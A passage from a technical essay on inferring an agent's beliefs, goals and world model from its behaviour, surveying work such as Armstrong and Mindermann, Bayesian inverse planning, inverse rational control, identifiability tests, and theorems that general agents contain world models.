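Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Savage avoided it by requiring that an outcome be worth the same in every state, which makes the probabilities in his theorem unique. But an observer can't confirm from the choices alone that the requirement is true. An engineer might have built the betting robot with prior odds of 1/3 and made charge three times as valuable on the right. It would make the same choices as a robot with even odds and equal values, so an observer who used Savage's method would get the prior wrong.

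The two readings of the agent that chose B are an extreme case of the same exchange between belief and value. In one reading, X is absent from the agent's beliefs, while in the other the agent has X in its beliefs but places no value on it.

McGregor and colleagues compare their result with the three best-known representation theorems, which show that consistent preferences can be described as maximising expected value. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from preferences between lotteries, Savage from preferences between acts and Ethan Bolker from preferences between propositions. Each theorem gives a description that is unique up to fairly simple transformations. In McGregor and colleagues' result, by contrast, the environments that single out a given policy can be of completely different kinds, as the photographer and the testing environment are. The classical theorems narrow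 the description further because they assume a full ranking of options, including many the agent will never face, which a biologist watching an ant does not have.

### Choosing the simplest explanation

A natural way to break the tie is to prefer the simplest combination of goal and beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, test this idea on a neighbouring problem. Their observer knows the environment and the agent's entire policy, and wants to recover its reward function, a rule that scores each action in each state. Because people are not perfectly rational, the observer must also infer a planner, which takes a reward function and returns a policy:

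planner(reward) = policy.

The planner includes all the agent's biases, limitations and false beliefs. With no restriction on planners, any reward function fits any policy, because the planner could return that policy whatever the reward. Watching the agent in more environments does not solve this. It does remove some other ambiguities about rewards, but only if the agent acts optimally in those environments.

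Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, so a simpler explanation is one that a shorter program can produce. They consider three deliberately absurd explanations:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always returns the observed policy.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
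- The agent gets −1 for doing what the policy does and 0 otherwise, and it always takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward.

Each is almost as simple as any explanation can be. Given any planner and reward that fit, a short program can run one on the other to get the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into one of the absurd explanations. So for some small constant c,

K(absurd explanation) ≤ K(simplest explanation that fits) + c.

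A similar argument shows that an observer can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. If an explanation fits, so does one that reverses the reward and has the planner pursue the reverse of whatever reward it is given. The click robot might want to avoid the source but always choose the worst turn for doing so. This explanation compensates for the different goal by changing the robot's competence, whereas the one at the start of this section changed its beliefs about clicks.

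These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible explanation must account for how strong each human bias is in each situation, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It must also settle questions on which people disagree, since judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person.

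That argument is much weaker for simple machines. The explanation "it faces the side where the source probably is" takes only a few lines of code, and so does the robot's policy, so the sensible explanation may be about as short as the absurd ones. Simplicity would then be no reason to either reject or choose the sensible explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so people must already share some such assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. With a robot, an observer might take these assumptions from the designer's specification.

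### Comparing agents with devices

The observer can also ask whether the system needs a goal-based description at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set up a contest between two kinds of description. A device is a system described directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent is one described by the function it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each from behaviour alone:

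P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = P(agent) / P(device) × P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device).

Orseau and colleagues illustrate the method with the paths of an object in a small grid-world. As a simplified example, suppose an object starts in the middle of one edge of an 11-by-11 grid and crosses in a straight line to the opposite edge in ten moves. If it is an agent, its goal is equally likely to be any of the other 120 squares and it takes a shortest path there, so the probability of this path is 1/120. If it is a device, it chooses one of four directions at random for each move, so the probability is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. With equal prior probabilities, the odds that the object is an agent are about 8,700 to 1.

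The result changes if the possible devices also include four that always move in one fixed direction, each with probability 1/8, leaving the remaining half for the random mover. The probability of the path given a device rises to about 1/8, and the same path now favours a device by about 15 to 1. The result therefore depends on which devices and goals the observer includes and on their prior probabilities.

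This lets the method avoid the no-go theorem. It doesn't need a kind of behaviour that only agents show, because an observer can give testing environments so little prior probability that they hardly affect the result. McGregor and colleagues object that the method requires well-defined classes of agents and non-agents in advance, and they doubt that the two can be distinguished in this way even in principle. Their theorem does not refute the calculation, but it means that the observer must justify the choice of classes and prior probabilities by something other than behaviour. If the calculation favours "agent", explanations that predict exactly the same behaviour, such as the first two robots in the stakes table, keep the same relative probabilities as before.

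### Allowing for limited memory

Requiring an agent to be optimal among all possible policies is very demanding. The robot whose counter sticks at 10 is not optimal for the photographer's environment, because it sometimes turns left when the source is probably on the right. An observer might still want to attribute the same goal and beliefs to it and blame the mistake on its small memory. McGregor and colleagues allow this by comparing an agent only with policies in a restricted class, such as those a machine with a given number of states could follow.

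They use a version of the absent-minded driver, a problem that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced. A driver on a motorway with endless identical exits wants to leave at the second one, but has no memory and can't tell how many exits have gone by. A driver who always continues never leaves, and one who always exits leaves at the first. If the driver continues with probability c at every exit, the probability of leaving at the second is c(1 − c). This is highest at c = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so tossing a fair coin at every exit is uniquely optimal among drivers with no memory. Random behaviour can therefore have a purpose when the class of agents is restricted, although the theorem for the unrestricted class rules this out.

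However, the attribution then no longer updates properly. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the updated task is to leave at the next one. A driver with a higher chance of exiting would do better, but the coin-tosser still exits only half the time. The same failure can occur with deterministic agents. Suppose an agent with two memory states must press a start button and from then on copy whichever of two lights it last saw. It needs a state for each light, which leaves none for the button, so its best policy uses one state for both the button and one of the lights. After the agent has started, that policy is no longer the best one for the rest of the task.

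McGregor and colleagues show that updating works for any class of policies in which an agent could follow one policy up to some point and then switch to another. The class of all deterministic policies has this property. Classes with limited memory generally don't, because an agent must use some of its memory to remember whether it has switched. Real agents have limited memory, so an observer who allows for this may have to give up beliefs that update consistently.

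McGregor and colleagues suspect that bounded rationality may eventually explain why some attributions are better than others, but say they have only begun to work this out. The observer must also choose how to restrict the class of policies. If the class contained only the robot's own policy, that policy would be optimal for every environment, just as a planner that ignores its reward is compatible with every reward. The restriction is informative only if the observer has evidence for it apart from the behaviour it is meant to explain, such as a measurement of the robot's memory capacity.

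## Estimating beliefs from recorded behaviour

Researchers who work with real recordings usually narrow the possible attributions in advance. They assume that the agent updates its beliefs and chooses its actions in a specific, roughly rational way, and then work out which beliefs and goals would have made the recorded actions likely. Cognitive scientists call this Bayesian inverse planning. It gives definite answers, but they depend partly on the assumption about rationality, so an observer who gets that assumption wrong can attribute beliefs the agent doesn't have.

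### Running a model of the agent backwards

The observer begins with a generative model, which is a step-by-step account of how beliefs and goals produce behaviour.

1. The agent has a goal g and an initial belief b₀. The observer gives each possible pair a prior probability, P(g, b₀).
2. At each step the environment is in some state y, and the agent receives a sensor value s with probability P(s | y).
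3. The agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule.
4. The agent takes action a with a probability proportional to exp(β Q), where Q is the value it expects from a, given its goal and present belief, minus the cost of the effort.

The number β sets how reliably the agent picks its best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always chooses the best action. Without some randomness, a single careless step would rule out an otherwise correct hypothesis.

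Bayes' rule then leads from the actions back to the goal and the initial belief:

P(g, b₀ | actions) ∝ P(g, b₀) × P(a₁ | b₁, g) × P(a₂ | b₂, g) × …

Here b₁, b₂ and so on are the agent's beliefs as it updates b₀ with each new sensor value. An observer who hasn't recorded the sensor values must average over the values the agent might have received.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) applies this model to a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) share two parking spots. From his office the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this say that he wanted Mexican food most and thought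 the Mexican truck was behind the building, although that truck never appears.

A smaller version with invented numbers and no Lebanese truck shows how the inference works. A meal is worth 3 at the student's favourite truck and 1 at the other, and walking round the building reduces the total by 1. The observer considers two possible favourites and two possible initial beliefs, treats all four combinations as equally likely, and sets β to 2.5. The student then walks round the building.

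| Favourite | Belief that the Mexican truck is there | Value of looking minus value of not looking | Chance of looking | Probability after he looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | 90% | +0.8 | 88% | 76% |
| Mexican | 10% | −0.8 | 12% | 10% |
| Korean | 90% | −1 | 8% | 7% |
| Korean | 10% | −1 | 8% | 7% |

The detour raises the probability that he prefers Mexican food from 50% to 87%, and the probability that he expected to find the Mexican truck from 50% to 83%. The two conclusions depend on each other. If the observer later learned that his favourite was Korean, the probability that he had expected the Mexican truck would fall back to 50%, because the detour would have been a mistake whatever he believed.

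### How well the model matches human judgement

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of an agent, drawn as a triangle, walking to food trucks. The participants rated how much the agent liked each truck and what it had initially believed about the far spot. In the second experiment, 176 people saw the agent's path but not the food carts, and had to infer the carts' locations from the path. They knew the agent's order of preference, and that its two favourite carts might be closed.

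The researchers compared the full model with three simpler ones. One assumed that the agent knew where everything was, and another assumed that walking took no effort. The third did not represent the agent's mental states and predicted the ratings from cues such as whether the agent moved towards a truck. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average human rating, on scenarios not used to fit the model.

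| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion cues predicted people's belief ratings as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues point out that the cues' predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within each, while people's ratings varied more finely. The cues also needed ten fitted weights in the first experiment and a new set of 48 in the second. Still, the belief ratings alone would be weak evidence that people reason with a model of a rational agent. The evidence for that comes from people's judgements about desires and cart locations.

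These correlations measure how well the model agrees with the participants, not whether it found the agent's real beliefs. The agent had no beliefs, because it was a triangle that the experimenters moved along paths they chose. The experiment tests an account of how people attribute beliefs, and the model can succeed at this even if it and the participants would both be wrong about a real student. The researchers also fitted β to the participants' ratings, so it estimates how rational people take the agent to be. They analysed only 73 of their 78 scenarios, because the other five did not make sense as the actions of a rational agent.

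Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that human observers are systematically wrong. They suggest that people may plan well when walking towards food, in which case the attributions could be accurate, but observers may expect the same rationality in situations where people do not plan well.

### From probabilities to statements about belief

People usually describe beliefs in sentences, not probabilities. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) extended the model to sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1". The player moves through a maze where doors block the way to some prizes and closed boxes may contain the keys. A language model translates each sentence into logic, and inverse planning gives the probability that the sentence is true. If the player needs a blue key and walks past box 1 without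 opening it, the probability that they believe box 1 holds a blue key drops sharply.

The model's answers correlated at 0.92 with the ratings of 100 people, assuming that observers start out thinking each sentence is as likely to be true as false. If observers instead start out treating every arrangement of keys as equally likely, the correlation falls to 0.86, because a sentence like "a red key in box 1 or box 2" is true in more arrangements than "a red key in box 1" and so starts out more likely. The estimate therefore depends partly on what the observer believes at the start. This version of the model also assumes that the player knows where all the keys are, so working out what the player believes is the same as working out where the keys are.

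The same group dropped that assumption in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), which lets the player be ignorant or mistaken. They gave each belief word a probability threshold fitted to human ratings. The threshold is 0.75 for "believes", 0.20 for "might" and 0.95 for "certain". By these thresholds, a click robot with p = 0.75 believes that the source is on the right from a count of 1 and is certain from a count of 3. With p = 0.6, it would need counts of 3 and 8.

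This model's correlation with human ratings was 0.76 over 20 mazes. It fell to 0.40 when the modelled player headed straight for its goal without planning to fetch keys, and to 0.10 when the player already knew where the keys were. GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, reached at most 0.52 on the same task. As with the food trucks, these correlations measure agreement with human observers.

In all this work, the researchers decide by hand which variables the agent model contains, such as whether the agent can be mistaken about the world. *AutoToM* (2025) automates this choice with a program that proposes a model for each situation and adjusts it before running the inference. The estimated beliefs still depend on which model the program selects.

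### Inverse rational control

Neuroscientists who record an animal's behaviour want to know what the animal itself believes, not what people would say about it. Inverse rational control estimates these beliefs by assuming that the animal does the best it can according to its own, possibly wrong, model of the task. The method estimates this model and the animal's rewards together. As *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) points out, inverse reinforcement learning estimates only the rewards, and inverse optimal control only the model.

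*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) describes the task with two sets of parameters. The first set, φ, describes how the world actually works, and the experimenter knows it. The second set, θ, describes how the animal believes the world works, how noisy its senses are and what it finds rewarding. The experimenter has to estimate θ from the states of the world and the animal's actions.

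The animal's sensor values are missing from the record because much of the noise arises inside its nervous system. The method fills them in by guessing. It starts from a trial value of θ, generates many series of sensor values that would be plausible given that value and the recorded behaviour, and works out the belief the animal would have held at each step. It then adjusts θ to increase

Σ [ ln O(s | y; θ) + ln π(a | b; θ) ],

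summed over all the steps and all the generated series, and repeats the process until θ settles. The first term is large when the generated sensor values are likely given the true state y, and the second when the recorded action is likely for an animal with belief b. The result is a maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the value of θ that makes the recorded behaviour most probable.

To calculate π, the experimenter has to know the best policy for every θ the search might try. Because finding each policy separately would be very slow, Kwon and colleagues train a single neural network that takes both θ and the belief as input and learns near-optimal policies for the whole family of tasks. They represent each belief as a bell curve and update it with an approximate version of Bayes' rule.

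Their test case is a navigation task in virtual reality. A "firefly" flashes briefly on the ground, and the agent earns a reward if it stops close enough to that place. There are no landmarks, so the agent can only judge its speed from the way the ground's texture moves past and add up its movements, and its uncertainty grows as it travels. Kwon and colleagues simulated an agent with known parameters, recorded 500 attempts of about 5 to 15 time steps each, and gave the method only the positions and actions. The estimated parameters closely matched the true ones. With fewer attempts, the likelihood surface was rougher and its peak was further from the true values. Real subjects repeat the task hundreds of times, so 500 attempts is a realistic amount of data.

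*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) applies inverse rational control to a foraging task. According to Pitkow, the subject was an artificial neural network that had learned to forage, and the researchers could compare its internal activity with the estimated beliefs. The test used no real animals, and the simulated agent belonged to the same family of models that the method searches.

Inverse optimal control has been more useful for continuous human movement. Dominik Straub and Constantin Rothkopf use it to analyse experiments in which people follow a moving target with a cursor. They assume linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and costs that grow with the square of the error. The optimal controller for such problems has an exact solution, so they don't need to train a network. Inverse optimal control usually estimates only a person's costs, but their version also estimates the person's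 perceptual noise and beliefs about how the target moves. Earlier analyses left out the noise and cost of moving the hand, which made people's perception seem worse than it was.

### Checking that the data can give an answer

An experimenter can find out before collecting any data whether a method could recover an agent's beliefs. They choose some parameter values, simulate an agent with them, fit the model to the simulated behaviour and check whether the fit returns the same values. They should also look at the shape of the likelihood around its peak. A narrow peak means that the data determine the parameters precisely. If the likelihood has a long ridge, the different parameter values along it fit almost equally well, and which one the fitting program returns is largely accidental.

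A noisy version of the click robot has such a ridge. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for facing the source and 0 otherwise, and chooses its turns by the exponential rule. If its confidence that the source is on the right is q, turning right is worth 2q − 1 more than turning left, so

P(turn right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2q − 1))).

The robot now turns the wrong way more often when it is less confident, so its mistakes give information about p that the original robot's turns did not. But a careful robot with little trust in the clicks can make as many mistakes as a careless one that trusts them more. At a count of 1, a robot with p = 0.6 and β = 5 turns right 73% of the time, and so does one with p = 0.75 and β = 2. If the experimenter never lets the count go beyond 1 in either direction, the two robots behave identically, so collecting more data will not help tell them apart.

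At a count of 2, the robots turn right 83% and 87% of the time. After 500 trials at that count, a typical record would favour the true robot by about 30 to 1. At a count of 3, the figures are 86% and 94%, and about 100 trials would give equally strong evidence. So a small change to the experiment can help more than running many more trials.

Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, make this kind of check systematic. Their subject is a person who sees or hears something, forms a noisy impression of it and reports the best estimate. The model of the person has a prior over stimuli, a likelihood that says how impressions depend on stimuli, and a loss function that says how bad each error is. For any one impression, the best estimate stays the same if the prior is multiplied by φ₁(y), the likelihood by φ₂(y) and the loss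 by φ₃(y), provided that for every stimulus y

φ₁(y) × φ₂(y) × φ₃(y) = c,

where c is a positive constant. This is the trade-off between belief and value that affected the betting robot, with the likelihood as a third place to move a factor to.

Experimenters can restrict the trade-off in several ways. They can assume that the likelihood comes from a specific kind of noise, pay people according to a known rule and assume that they adopt it as their loss function, or measure one component in a separate experiment. To see how well a design works, Acerbi and colleagues pick a plausible reference person θ* and calculate how much support the person's data would give, on average, to any other set of parameters θ. For N trials, support for θ falls below support for θ* by approximately

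N × Σ Pᵢ D(responses of θ* to stimulus i ‖ responses of θ to stimulus i),

where Pᵢ is the share of trials that use stimulus i and D is the divergence introduced earlier. More trials widen a gap that exists but can't create one where D is zero for every stimulus, as with the robots at a count of 1.

Acerbi and colleagues apply this to a task in which people reproduce a time interval of between 494 and 847 milliseconds. A person's answers vary partly because of noise in their perception of the interval and partly because of noise in their finger movements. In the baseline design, different combinations of the two kinds of noise fit the data about equally well, and the recovered values disagree with the true ones. Measuring a person's movement noise separately would leave much less room for error in the estimate of their perceptual noise. In a second task, where people judge speed with a prior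 that favours slow movement, the recovered prior and noise were fairly robust.

More recent theoretical work is more optimistic. Wei and Hahn (2024), in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, argue that these models are identifiable in principle under broad conditions, both when people estimate a quantity and when they choose between two options. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition*, a later preprint, also contrasts its analysis with earlier pessimism. This is compatible with the trade-off above, because that trade-off holds for a single impression, whereas the experimenter sees a spread of responses to each stimulus. If the person's likelihood matches the noise in their senses, that spread reveals something about the likelihood. However, with only a few hundred trials, even an identifiable model can still have a long ridge of parameter values that fit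 almost equally well.

### When the assumption of rationality is wrong

A recovery test shows that inverse rational control works for agents that fit its assumptions, but not whether a real animal fits them. The method assumes that an animal's mistakes come from a wrong model of the task, so if they have another cause, such as poor memory, it is likely to misidentify that cause as a false belief.

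Suppose a click robot has a leaky memory. Each click still changes its counter by 1, but the counter then loses a tenth of its value. An observer assumes that the robot has a perfect memory and updates by Bayes' rule, and tries to estimate how often the robot believes the source changes sides. When the evidence is fairly even, losing a tenth of the counter has almost the same effect as allowing a 5% chance that the source changes sides after each click. The observer will therefore mistake the robot's forgetting for a belief that the source changes sides about once every 20 clicks.

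The two explanations predict different behaviour after a long run of right clicks. With p = 0.75, a robot that believed in the swaps would never be more than about 93% confident once it had allowed for the next swap, and three left clicks would make it favour the left, whereas the leaky robot would need seven. If the record contained no long runs, an observer would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

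In a 2018 study, Kaushik Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had people do a version of the firefly task, and the participants tended to travel too far. They might have forgotten part of the distance they had covered, or they might have expected to move slowly and so underestimated their speed. The researchers fitted a model of each explanation, and the expectation of slow speeds explained the errors better.

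*Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures* reports a similar problem in a task where a hidden state sometimes reversed. When people learned about this state from the outcomes of their own choices, they behaved as if they expected fewer reversals than they did when learning from cues alone. Before accepting this interpretation, the researchers checked whether people had instead treated the evidence as less reliable, lost track of it over time, discounted whatever contradicted their last choice, or switched between following the evidence and following their prior. Participants were equally sensitive to the evidence in both conditions and showed no sign of forgetting it within a sequence, which counts against several of these alternatives.

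Another check is to test the method on people whose instructions are known. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* did this for goals. The researchers told human participants which of two objectives to pursue and confirmed that they could recover it from the participants' movements before applying the method to monkeys. An experimenter could test beliefs similarly by telling people how often a source changes sides and checking whether the method recovers that figure. Even so, monkeys might make mistakes for reasons that people don't.

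The observer can also assume less about how beliefs change. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) estimates how an agent's beliefs about rewards change over time without assuming that the agent follows Bayes' rule, and without a record of the rewards it received. The observer then doesn't have to explain every departure from Bayes' rule as a false belief, but allowing more kinds of updating also leaves more ways to explain the same record. The estimate still requires some assumption about how beliefs lead to actions.

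In *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, Xue and Rahnev argue that the broad claim that human cognition is Bayesian is hard to falsify. They propose testing the narrower claim that the mind explicitly uses Bayes' rule as part of its procedure. The click robot does not explicitly use Bayes' rule, although its turns fit Bayesian updating perfectly.

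## Recovering a model of the world from an agent that accepts many goals

Methods that estimate an agent's beliefs from recordings have to assume something about how the agent reasons. If the agent will attempt any goal an observer gives it, the observer can instead assume only that it performs reasonably well, and ask what it must know about its environment to do so. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the agent's choices can then reveal how its environment works.

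Richens and colleagues describe recovering the model as the missing one of three problems that involve a goal, a policy and a model of the environment. Planning works out a policy from a model and a goal. Inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning work out the goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues work out the model from a policy and its goals. They need the agent's policy for many goals, just as inverse reinforcement learning needs its policy in many environments to determine a reward function fully.

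### What the agent must be able to do

The recovered model is the set of transition probabilities P(y′ | y, a), the chance that action a takes the environment from state y to state y′. The method assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that these probabilities never change, and that the agent always sees the current state. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.

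A simple goal is to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. An observer can combine simple goals into an ordered sequence and can let the agent choose between several sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, which requires every action in a series to succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, d, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

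The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. For every goal up to depth d, it must satisfy

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy achieves the goal).

The number δ is the agent's maximum failure rate. An agent with δ = 0 is optimal, and one with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as the best possible policy. Richens and colleagues do not assume that the agent plans, follows Bayes' rule or has consistent preferences.

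### Finding the point where the agent switches

Suppose a delivery robot has to use a stiff door. When it is at the door (state y) and pushes (action a), it gets through to the next room (state y′) with probability p. The observer wants to work out p from the robot's choices, and offers it a goal with two alternatives:

- turn left now, then push the door 100 times and get through at most k times;
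- turn right now, then push the door 100 times and get through more than k times.

The robot goes back to the door after each push. Turning has no effect on the door, and any two different actions could replace the left and right turns. Since the robot can't influence how many pushes work, its only decision is the first turn, which commits it to one alternative. It should turn right if k is very low and left if k is very high. The observer asks about each k, finds the lowest one at which the robot turns left, and divides it by 100 to estimate p.

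If p is 0.3, the chance of getting through more than 29 times is 54%, so an optimal robot turns right at k = 29. The chance of getting through at most 30 times is 55%, so it turns left at k = 30, which gives an estimate of 0.30 for p.

A robot with δ = 0.5 has more freedom, because it can choose the less likely alternative as long as that alternative's chance of success is at least half that of the other. At k = 28 the chances are 38% for "at most" and 62% for "more than", so the robot might already turn left. At k = 31 they are 63% and 37%, so it might still turn right. At k = 32 they are 71% and 29%, and it has to turn left. Its first switch therefore comes between k = 28 and k = 32.

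For N pushes the depth is 2N + 1, because the robot must make its first turn and then, for each push, reach the door and get the right result. Here d is 201. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

| Maximum failure rate δ | Where the robot can first switch | Guaranteed limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 | 28 to 32 | 0.065 |
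| 0.9 | 24 to 36 | 0.145 |

An observer can learn a good deal about the door even from a robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible policy, because at most values of k one alternative is almost certain to fail. The observer learns more from longer goals. With 10,000 pushes, the limit for δ = 0.9 falls to about 0.015. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that can achieve very long goals must have learned an accurate model, even if it often fails.

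The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If the door opened once in 200 pushes, the most likely result of 100 pushes would be no successes, and an optimal robot would turn left even at k = 0. It would do the same if the door opened once in 1,000 pushes, so the estimate would be 0 in both cases. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent, or one with only short goals, need not learn about every rare transition.

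### Betting before looking

The robot's first turn commits it to a guess about the door before it has tried the door. In many long tasks, a robot that knew nothing about the door but learned quickly could do well by pushing it a few times and then deciding what to do. That wouldn't work here, because the robot would already have turned by the time it tried the door.

In 1991 Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations, because a robot can keep consulting the world. Richens and colleagues reply that there is "no model-free path to general agents", meaning that an agent can't become generally capable without learning a model, however it is trained. Their proof supports this for agents that must choose well before gaining any experience of the environment. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that succeeds only by consulting the world as it goes along,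 as Brooks's robots could.

### Experiments with agents that sometimes fail completely

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure on simulated agents. Each agent chose between a run of successes and a run of failures, such as three successful pushes in a row or ten failed ones. The randomly generated environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. Each agent had learned about the environment from a random walk of between 500 and 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length of walk. The procedure had access only to the agents' choices. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of these walk lengths and three maximum goal depths.

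| Steps in the agent's training | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

All of these agents violated the theorem's main assumption. At every depth, each agent failed completely at some goals that the best policy could achieve, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no useful limit on the error. But their average failure rates could still be low. Richens and colleagues measured the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%, and found that the recovered model's average error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that depth, the same rate as the theorem's limit.

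The agents were also built to have models, since each one estimated the transition probabilities from its random walk and planned with them. So the experiment shows that the procedure can extract a model from an agent known to have one, but it does not show that agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

The remaining errors were probably in the agents' own models. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so each comes up about 100 times in a walk of 10,000 steps. For an outcome with a true probability of 0.2, the observed frequency will then typically be off by about 0.03. After 500 steps, with about five tries of each combination, the typical error is about 0.14. These figures are close to the lowest errors in the table, 0.031 and 0.155, which suggests that the procedure recovered the agents' models fairly faithfully, including their mistakes.

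### Immediate goals and single rewards

The error formula gives no limit for goals of depth 1. To find out whether this was only a weakness of their proof, Richens and colleagues considered a myopic agent, which is optimal for any goal it must achieve at the next step but may be useless for longer goals. They proved that its policy puts no limits on any individual transition probability.

The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal for every immediate goal, so any myopic policy is compatible with any values of the probabilities. For example, if a myopic robot pushes the door instead of pulling it, the observer learns that pushing works at least as well as pulling, but both might work nine times in ten or once in a thousand. In the goals about 100 pushes, by contrast, the robot makes its first turn to choose between two predictions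 about the door, not to open it, so the observer learns which prediction the robot prefers.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that the goals in the theorem seem "unnatural". They consider an agent that maximises one reward over time, which is the usual kind of goal in reinforcement learning, and ask how much an observer learns about the environment from its best policy. If the observer starts out treating all possible environments as equally likely, the answer is exactly

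number of states × log₂(number of actions)

bits, for any reward that isn't the same in every state.

With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ policies that choose an action from the present state. Take the best policy in some environment, and in one state swap the effects of the action it chooses and another action. This gives an equally likely environment in which the best policy chooses the other action in that state. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible environments, and learning which one is best reduces the possibilities by a factor of 5²⁰, or about 46 bits. A full description of the environment would need 1,900 independent probabilities, so an agent can be perfect at one task and still reveal very little about how its world works. The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives a nearly complete model because it requires competence at many goals, including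 goals designed to reveal each probability.

### Agents that act at random

The original theorem covers only deterministic agents in fully observed environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

An agent that acts partly at random might turn left on one occasion and right on another when offered the same goal. The observer then looks for the k at which a left turn becomes more likely than a right turn. This works only if δ is below 1/2. For any k, the chances of "at most k" and "more than k" add up to 1, so a robot that tosses a fair coin to choose its turn and then does its best succeeds half the time. The best choice succeeds at most 100% of the time, so the robot succeeds at least half as often as the best choice. Its failure rate is therefore at most 1/2, yet the observer can learn nothing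 about the door from its turns.

The guarantee is also weaker than for deterministic agents. With 100 pushes, p = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, the limit on the error rises from about 0.051 to 0.081. The observer must know the probabilities of the first turns, and in practice would have to offer each goal many times to estimate them.

Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals that a deterministic agent has to be good at. The goal with 100 pushes includes 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, because each order of successes and failures counts separately. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, like those in the experiments. If p is 0.3, an optimal robot would bet on three failures in a row (34%) over one success (30%), but on one success over four failures in a row (24%). These two choices show that p is between 0.276 and 0.318, and the goals have a depth of at most 9. As the goals get longer, the error falls roughly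 in proportion to log N / N, compared with 1/√N for the original limit.

### Agents that cannot see where they are

Cifuentes's result for partially observed environments holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Suppose the delivery robot has no working sensors. It can still achieve a goal about 100 pushes by turning left or right and then moving at random, because with unlimited time it is certain to reach the door and push it 100 times. Each push still works with probability p. The robot needs knowledge only to choose its first turn, and to choose well it must know roughly how often a push opens the door.

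The procedure recovers the transition probabilities between the real states of the environment, including states that the agent can't tell apart. It doesn't recover where the agent thinks it is or how its sensor values depend on the state, so the observer doesn't get a belief map. The original theorem doesn't provide one either, because it applies to agents that see the whole state and so have nothing hidden to form beliefs about.

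This extension depends on how the observer states the goals. Cifuentes describes them in terms of the real states, so the robot can achieve a goal without ever finding out. If the goals instead referred only to the robot's observations, and those were always the same, an optimal robot wouldn't need to know anything about the door. It is still unknown which probabilities an observer could recover with such goals in less extreme environments. The proof also assumes there is no deadline. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, because moving at random would no longer be optimal.

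### Causal models

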